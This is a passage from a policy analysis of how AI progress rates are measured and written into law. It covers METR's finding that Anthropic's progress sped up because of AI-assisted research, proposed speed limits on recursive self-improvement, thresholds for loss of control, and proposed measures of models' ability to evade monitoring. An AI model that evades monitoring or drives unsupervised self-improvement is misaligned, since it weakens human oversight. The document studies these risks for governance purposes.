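### Trend claims in Congress

There is little evidence of how members of Congress respond to a measured rate of AI progress, but the White House has given them one. In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) called task length "a helpful lens" and reported that it had doubled every seven months for six years. The same passage appears in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the economic report that the president sends to Congress each year.

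The chapter came out in April, after METR had published a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. The seven-month figure was still correct for the whole period, but readers who wanted to know the current pace needed both. The chapter also said that AI agents were "currently unable to carry out substantive projects by themselves", citing METR's announcement from March 2025. The same paragraph described the trend but didn't use it to question whether this year-old finding still held.

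The clearest example of a trend claim at a hearing is from 4 June 2026, when a House cybersecurity subcommittee discussed Mythos and similar models. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole argued that the models' abilities followed "a longstanding trendline" and should not have surprised anyone. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He wanted Congress to strengthen existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones.

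His main evidence was a forecast researchers made in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test made of real bug reports, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos then scored 93%, which Meserole called only slightly above the projection. But near the top of a test, a small gain in score can be a large drop in failures. Mythos failed 7% of the tasks, about half as many as the forecast implied and about a third as many as the models just before it. The scores support steady progress over the whole period, but they can't rule out a jump at the end.

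Meserole also listed software flaws that AI had found: one in 2024, 15 in the spring of 2025 and about 20 that summer. Another witness told the subcommittee that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 flaws found with Mythos. These counts depend on how hard people look, so they can't establish a trend or a break in one. In arguing for the trend, Meserole left out AISI's finding, published the month before, that Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above its trend for cyber tasks.

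The members didn't question any of this, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, said that Mythos could help with cyberattacks "in a manner that no other tool has been able to do before". His statement is hard to reconcile with Meserole's account, but nobody asked about the difference. Members also asked about Chinese models, surveillance and whether companies should have to submit models for vetting.

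A different trend did prompt a follow-up question when Meserole told Vince Fong, a Republican, that foreign models, once perhaps 12 to 18 months behind American ones, were now about four to six months behind. Fong immediately asked whether the United States needed its own strategy for open models. Unlike a rising score on a software test, a shrinking lead over China has an obvious consequence for policy.

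At the end, Meserole said that this was the third time in three or four years that AI had surprised policymakers but not experts. The chairman, Andy Ogles, agreed that Congress "tends to move quite slowly" and needed to hear about new abilities sooner, so that each release would not become an emergency. Two days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary early government access to the most advanced models. Magaziner said he was glad that the Mythos model had "scared at least some people in the administration enough" to take AI safety seriously.

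## METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, and proposals to set a pace

Most evaluators can test only the models that companies release. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment that also covered unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR's staff think most of the speed-up comes from AI, which Anthropic's researchers now use for much of their work.

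According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team worked from records and did not try out the unreleased models.

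### How an index combines benchmarks

METR measured the pace with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index like this can compare models that have no benchmark in common, because other models and benchmarks link them.

Suppose an older model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a medium one. In the simplest version of Epoch's equation, this puts the model two units above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and level with the medium one. A newer model is never tested on the easy benchmark, but scores 88% on the medium one and 27% on a hard one. This puts the newer model two units above the older model, and the hard benchmark one unit above the newer model. The index also implies scores for the tests nobody ran: about 98% for the newer model on the easy benchmark, and about 5% for the older model on the hard one.

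An error at one step in such a chain of benchmarks affects later estimates. If the newer model had seen answers to the medium benchmark in training, its estimated capability would be too high, and so would the estimated difficulty of the hard benchmark and the estimated capability of every later model measured with it. Scores near the top are especially sensitive to errors. A rise from 98% to 99% raises estimated capability by 0.7 units, while a rise from 50% to 51% raises it by 0.04, so a few faulty questions can greatly change the estimate for a leading model.

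A claim that progress was "twice as fast" in one period as in another is meaningful even though the index's units are arbitrary. Doubling every score would double the growth rate in every period, so the ratio of two rates would stay the same.

### The pace before and after October 2025

METR compared how many points a year Anthropic's models gained from March 2024 to October 2025 with how many they have gained since:

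$$r = \frac{\text{points per year since October 2025}}{\text{points per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}$$

METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who redrew METR's chart gives the recent pace as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. Figures for two older models in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) are consistent with that earlier pace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months later, scores 140, which is 15 points a year.

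METR's staff are less sure of the number than its confidence interval suggests, and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. To see how this uncertainty affects a forecast, suppose a time horizon had been doubling every seven months and its growth rate rose in step with the index. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 22-fold if progress were 1.3 times as fast, 116-fold if twice as fast, and about 1,250-fold if three times as fast.

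Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The 1.4 estimate is more relevant to an industry-wide rule, though METR had this kind of internal data only from Anthropic.

It can also be hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. Suppose Claude Mythos Preview had brought a one-off gain of 14 points and progress had otherwise continued at 15 points a year. Anthropic would have gained 29 points that year, as on the faster trend, but would gain only 15 the next. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could defend the single-jump explanation, but thinks the unreleased models rule it out. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change of pace, a pace 1.63 times the old one fitted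 the data quite well.

METR's finding meets the standard set out earlier for telling officials that a rate has changed. It covers the required minimum of one year and more than the required six models, and its interval excludes 1, which would mean no change. The size of the change is much less certain than the fact that the rate changed.

AP (2026) gave a simpler version on the same day, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Readers could take this to mean that Anthropic releases twice as many models. Someone briefing an official could instead say: "METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, on tasks with clear criteria for success. The true figure could plausibly be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3."

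### What caused the speed-up?

METR needed only scores and dates to measure the change. To work out how much of it was due to AI's help, METR had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without that help, because there is no version of Anthropic without Claude to compare against.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the extra progress, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident the cause was not faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025.

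*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that the attribution implies a gain of roughly ten times for individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. If each source supplied half of the old growth and only the researchers' half sped up, it would have to grow three times as fast to double the total. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to roughly ten because good ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

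The agreement between those two figures is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the speedup more objectively, starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good as it used to be, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and a doubling would in any case be well below Cotra's figure of ten.

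More computing power for experiments could fill the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$. If Anthropic also doubles the computing power for experiments, progress doubles. Tadepalli therefore concludes that AI itself contributes a little under half of the acceleration. However, he infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentive to buy it. The gain from that computing power could also be credited to AI if Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers more productive.

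A pseudonymous blogger offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then continued steadily at the new pace. Nobody credited coding agents for this, because they were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar speed-up in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This would help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies, because OpenAI's 2024 speed-up raises the earlier rate of progress.

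If the faster progress came from a late gain from a new training method, Anthropic should stay on a straight line at the new pace, while a feedback loop could make the line steeper as the models get better at research. A straight line wouldn't rule out a feedback loop, though, because according to Cotra, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace.

### The evidence Anthropic withheld

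METR's staff saw internal data that could help decide between these explanations, but readers can't see most of it. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

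That is a respectable reason, especially for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down. But the redactions mostly cover the evidence for attributing the faster progress to AI. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are missing, and dprkay found that one Anthropic researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic had blacked out what it was. METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks is also missing. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore treats METR's finding of no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months as only slight evidence that AI research will keep speeding up.

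METR's independence gives its estimate some credibility. Brinsa reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, although Anthropic could decline its requests for data. METR has also criticised the company publicly. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results, but found the company's published evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. An official who trusts METR's honesty still can't rule out a similar mistake in METR's own work, because outsiders can't check the evidence.

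Outsiders can check the change of pace, which nostalgebraist says is visible in Epoch's ordinary index without any internal models. An adviser could confirm that in an afternoon. The 80% figure has to be taken largely on expert authority, because outsiders can't see the evidence behind it, so it is a good reason to investigate but a poor basis for a rule.

Whether some rules would work depends on why progress sped up. If AI's help is the main cause, restricting how companies use new models in research should slow progress. If computing power for experiments matters more, limiting that would work better, as Tadepalli argues. If Anthropic has only caught up with a training method that OpenAI adopted earlier, neither restriction addresses the cause, and the pace may already have settled. A legislator needs the redacted evidence to choose between these rules.

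Governments can ask for the full report. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress look at it, and endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A confidential briefing would be quicker than a subpoena and would keep the details from competitors. A second team of evaluators could also examine the same data, without publishing it, and report whether they reach the same conclusion.

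Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, which he thinks fits what the companies had been saying. He also thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that can improve itself without people less than a year away. He praises Anthropic for allowing the study but would have liked fewer redactions. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on public models, which outsiders can test. The next day, Ramez Naam published a comparison of benchmarks with real work that used internal figures from OpenAI and Google but none from Anthropic.

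Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures are useful for estimating the pace of AI development, but Anthropic both defines and reports them.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it has written for itself, already includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its progress. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, progress must be, or look likely to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

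Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded twofold. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

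In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

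METR's interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to settle whether progress has passed a threshold of two. A rule with that threshold has to specify whether it applies to the central estimate or to one end of the interval. On METR's figures, a cautious rule that takes effect once the upper end passes two would already apply, but one that waits for the lower end would not. The choice of baseline matters as much. Progress of 29 points a year is 1.9 times as fast as a baseline of 15, but it would be only 1.45 times as fast if Anthropic found an earlier period with 20 points a year.

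### Amodei's waiting period

In September, before METR finished its study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human involvement), and powers to pace the most advanced development. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

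The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company has such a model ready every 120 days and can't begin the next one without it, the wait would stretch the cycle to 180–210 days and cut the pace by 33–43%. Progress at twice the historical rate would fall to 1.1–1.3 times that rate. The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait.

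A big advantage of a fixed wait is that nobody has to measure the rate of progress. The wait also takes up a larger share of a shorter cycle, so it slows companies more when progress is faster. But regulators would still have to define "much stronger". If they defined it as a gain of ten index points, a company could build three models in a row, each nine points better than the last, and gain 27 points without waiting. Regulators could close that loophole by comparing each model with the last one that went through the wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

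### Perplexity as a limit

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on the limits and revise them over time. They would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

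OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick a week or so earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he wants companies to share one measure, perplexity. It describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability $p_i$ to each token that actually comes next. Over $N$ tokens,

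$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

$L$ is the loss, and a lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability is one half, the perplexity is 2.

A limit based on perplexity has advantages over a limit on computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computers more efficiently. A company that trains a better model on the same machines would stay within a computing limit, but the improvement would show up in the model's perplexity. Companies can also measure perplexity before the later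 stages of training, early enough to stop.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The biggest is that companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The table gives the examples oaoage lists from Kaplan's post.

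| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index, which is about a year of progress at Anthropic's old pace. A limit based on loss would not have reflected any of that gain. It could even have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which has a worse loss but a much higher index score than GPT-4.5. Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model compares with people, which is the basis of Altman and Brockman's proposal.

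Kaplan's second objection is that companies can change the measured loss by altering how they train a model or format the test. While loss is only a research tool, a company has good reason to measure it accurately, because it uses the result to plan expensive training. Once a limit depends on loss, the company benefits from recording a higher one. It could test the model on text in an unfamiliar format, or stop the first stage of training slightly early and recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. The recorded loss would then stay within the limit while the models kept improving, so officials could no longer rely on it.

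Other measures have the same problem. Companies now tune their models to score high on benchmarks, and a limit on a capability index would give them a reason to make models score low. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the training it replaces.

OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate loss with their own code, so people can currently compare only the slopes of their curves. An outside body could test every model on the same secret text, which would make the loss levels comparable and prevent tricks with the format, but would not show the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all three at once, but the third requires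 working out how much of any speedup is due to AI, which METR could do only tentatively after 11 weeks inside Anthropic.

### Who would set the pace?

By early December 2026, none of these proposals was law. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. In September, Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, had raised a related worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

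Sacks's charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A waiting period for much stronger models would hold back the leading company most, if it applies only to frontier models. Compulsory audits and risk assessments are easier for a rich company to afford than for a new one, so they could protect the leaders from competition. The choice of measure raises the same suspicion. OpenAI proposed one that misses most of the gains from reasoning models, a type of model OpenAI pioneered, and METR had to judge Anthropic's pace on an index that Anthropic maintains. A government could reduce both problems by having its own evaluators run the tests, but they would need at least the access METR had and the power to decide what to publish.

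## Laws, codes and reports designed to be updated

The pacing proposals of late 2026 are not law, but some existing rules already provide for updates. Companies that follow an EU code of practice must forecast when their models will become more dangerous. In California, a state department must review the legal definition of an advanced model every year. The International AI Safety Report, which has no legal force, was once a yearly publication and now has shorter updates between editions.

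### A forecast for each risk

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large cyberattacks and biological weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the act is vague about what this means in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, so a company can sign it or show another way that it complies with the act.

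The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each company to write a framework that describes how it manages risk. For each main risk, the company defines tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies, but it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

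The company is therefore forecasting when its model will cross a threshold. Suppose its next cyber tier begins when a model can reliably complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and its best model manages 10-hour tasks. The tier is two doublings away. The company would expect to reach it in 16 months at the eight-month doubling time that AISI published in 2025, or in about nine months at AISI's later figure of 4.7 months. The Code requires a fresh assessment of the framework at least every 12 months, so a company using the older figure could reach the tier before its next assessment, having expected to reach it afterwards.

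The Code partly protects against this. A company must reassess its framework early if a model's capabilities have changed materially or are likely to. It must also use "best efforts" to collect information for its estimates after a model is on sale. Most importantly, the safeguards for a tier become due when a model reaches the tier, whatever date the company predicted. If the predicted date is too late, the company mainly loses preparation time. That can still be serious, because a company can't build strong security against model theft in a few weeks.

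Companies also make a shorter-term forecast in the report they write on each model. They describe in general terms how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ in capability. For their most capable models, they normally have to update the report at least every six months. An official may find this forecast more useful than the distant date, since a company usually knows what it is training now.

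### Who sees the forecast?

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company approving it. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, and an estimate of when a company will have a much stronger model could easily count as that.

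OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the Code, on 28 May 2026. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It doesn't place OpenAI's current models in a tier, and it gives no estimate of when a model will reach the next one. Other companies are free to publish such estimates, and METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for them with a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

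OpenAI's tiers also show how hard the forecast is to make. In the top cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A doubling time alone can't give a date for that, because someone first has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as hardened. OpenAI also sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because the company can't rule it out. A forecast therefore needs to specify whether it predicts when a model will be shown to have crossed the threshold or when OpenAI will no longer be able to rule that out, which will probably be earlier.

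The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons is better designed because its baseline is fixed. A model reaches that tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the tools available at the time, the baseline would rise as ordinary chatbots improved, and a model could be far more dangerous than anything available in 2021 without counting as a significant change.

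Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, run its own tests and request corrections. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the AI Office is still enforcing definitions that are partly the companies' own and hard to compare. This makes the companies' forecasts hard to compare too. If one company expects to reach its next cyber tier in 2027 and another in 2029, the second may be progressing more slowly or may have set a higher tier. The Code's commitments also don't explicitly require companies to check old estimates against what happened. The AI Office could do this itself, since it will have successive versions of the estimates.

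The Code needs people to keep it up to date. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints, the experts who led the drafting complained that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to watch the frontier of AI development. They wanted a technical foresight unit and regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years. The AI Office has since made some progress. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it presented a survey of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's advisory forum on 16 November 2026.

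### Thresholds in computing power

California's SB 53 does not depend on a forecast of AI capability. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a "frontier model", defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risk, but can largely choose the methods themselves.

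The EU threshold is ten times lower. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, though the provider can contest this. A common approximation for the operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is over the EU's threshold and under California's.

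Lawyers like such thresholds because a company can work out before training whether the law will apply, without running a capability test or arguing about human baselines. But a fixed number becomes outdated in two ways. Suppose the most capable model today took $10^{25}$ operations to train, the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, and better methods cut the computing power needed for any given ability to a third each year. In two years the leading model will take $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, so the EU threshold will also cover models trained with a tenth as much computing power. A model as capable as today's best will need only $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations and will fall below both laws' thresholds.

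Raising the threshold solves the first problem and makes the second worse, so a regulator has to decide whether to cover the most advanced models or the dangerous ones. The EU Code's drafters wanted to cover the most advanced. They had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would be covered, and warned that within a few years hundreds of models could exceed $10^{25}$ operations. They suggested raising the threshold or using measures other than computing power. Anthropic (2026) proposed combining $10^{25}$ operations with a minimum company size of either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. This would exempt small companies but would not cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and that a threshold based on capability may then make sense.

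Training compute leaves out the computing power people use when they run a model, which made a large difference in AISI's cyber tests. Capability thresholds have problems too. Akhtar and colleagues found that tests saturate, so a law that names a test may need updating even sooner than one that names a number of operations. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in a collection of outside research for the Commission, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, but acknowledges that the benchmarks are still in development.

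### Who can change the number?

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to examine recent evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions. The recommendations go to the legislature, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, and do not change the definitions on their own.

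If legislators acted on the first review and followed the same calendar as SB 53, they would pass a bill in September 2027 and the new definition would apply from January 2028. If a development came just after a review, it might be a year until the next review and another year until the law changed. The legislature might also ignore the recommendation.

The state gets other information sooner. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send its emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. Officials could therefore learn of a problem in the spring and still have to apply the old definition for another year or more.

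In Europe, Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold with a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which either can extend to six. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Amending the threshold this way is much faster than passing a new law, but the Commission has no yearly deadline for reconsidering it. The Commission would be more likely to use its power if it had a deadline like California's, and California's review would work better if it came with a power like the Commission's.

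### A yearly report that was too slow

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on advanced AI for governments. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations support it. The first full edition, published in January 2025, was out of date before it came out. Writing finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced test results for o3, so Bengio added a note saying that the new model had done far better than earlier ones on several difficult tests.

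In October 2025 Bengio's team published the first of its shorter Key Updates, because it judged that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. The update focused on capabilities and their implications for risk. It described the pace of progress largely through examples, such as models that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and attributed recent gains mainly to new training methods and more computing power when models are used. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November.

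The full 2026 edition, published on 3 February, reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. That is more than a threefold increase, or a doubling time of under eight months. The report separately describes three plausible paths to 2030, without choosing between them: progress could slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

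This is a good way to present a trend, because readers can accept the measured growth without accepting a forecast. It helps planners less, because it doesn't show how likely each outcome is. The half-hour figure was also soon out of date, as METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its graph that same month with an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

A short update written a few weeks after a striking launch may present one model as evidence that the pace of progress has changed, as many commentators did with GPT-5. A yearly report is less prone to this because it looks across many releases. Frequent updates are therefore better for reporting new abilities than for announcing a new rate of progress.

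### Delay, certainty and a wrong trend

The table compares the three devices.

| Device | Delay | Legal certainty | Effect of a wrong trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required forecast (EU Code) | Up to a year between regular assessments, or less after a major change | A signatory knows it must forecast, but sets the tiers itself | Safeguards are ready too late, or too early |
| Scheduled review (SB 53) | Up to a year for the review, then about another for a new law | High, because the definition stays the same until legislators change it | Small, because reviewers can use what has already happened |
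| Shorter reports (International AI Safety Report) | Nine months from the first edition to the first update | None, because the reports have no legal effect | The next update can correct it, but readers may already have acted |

A mistaken trend estimate does the least damage when officials use it to schedule reviews. If they wrongly believe that AI cyber capabilities double every three months and hold a review six months early, they lose some staff time. Writing the same estimate into a threshold that rises automatically could leave dangerous models outside the law long before anyone notices the mistake.

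The three devices would also work better together. The AI Office could use companies' confidential forecasts to decide when to reconsider its threshold, and a public report could explain the decision without revealing any company's plans. The legal duty would still depend on a number or ability that a company can check.

### Rules that need no forecast

Some of the Code's best provisions work however fast AI improves. A company that follows the Code has two days to report that its model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten to report a death. Each period starts when the company learns of its model's involvement, so nobody has to predict when models will become capable of such harm.

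Another provision of the Code adjusts as open models improve. It requires companies to protect their models against theft, but exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download, since there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free. If AISI is right that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, a leading model will typically become exempt after about that long. If the gap widens, the requirement will last longer without anyone amending the text. Companies and regulators may still disagree about which model is more capable, since a model can be better at cyberattacks and worse at biology.

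In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader argument for relying less on capability trends. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

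Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether trials can become faster, and criticise both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. For a health ministry, a doubling time for software tasks is a poor guide to when patients will benefit, and the number of trials that regulators can handle may be a much better one.

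This argument is strong when adoption is slow. Suppose a system becomes good enough for hospitals in either one year or two, and hospitals then take eight years to adopt it. The full effect arrives after nine or ten years, so even a large error in the capability forecast makes little difference. If a new hacking ability also takes one or two years to arrive, but criminals can use it within a month, the effect arrives after 13 or 25 months, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the forecast.

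The argument is therefore much stronger for jobs, medicine and public services than for cyberattacks. An attacker doesn't need a hospital to reorganise itself, but the hospital may need months to repair its systems. Slow organisations delay both the benefits of AI and the defences against it. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that resilience is the most neglected defence and should become central. Better backups and faster repairs are useful whatever the doubling time, and so was most of the advice British ministers gave businesses in April.

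AI companies are a harder case for Kapoor and colleagues because these companies can adopt their own models almost at once. If AI speeds up AI research, few of the usual obstacles would delay a new capability's effect on the next model. The researchers take this possibility seriously and want tests that give early warning of it. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models.

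These plans depend on measuring progress and would not replace forecasts with fixed rules. But the argument for them suggests using different measurements for different laws. A labour ministry should track how many employers use AI and what happens to their staff. A cyber security agency should track what models can do and how long organisations take to fix known flaws. If attackers can use a new ability within a month and the average hospital takes six months to install a fix, the agency has good reason to speed up fixes, whether the next doubling in capability takes four months or eight.
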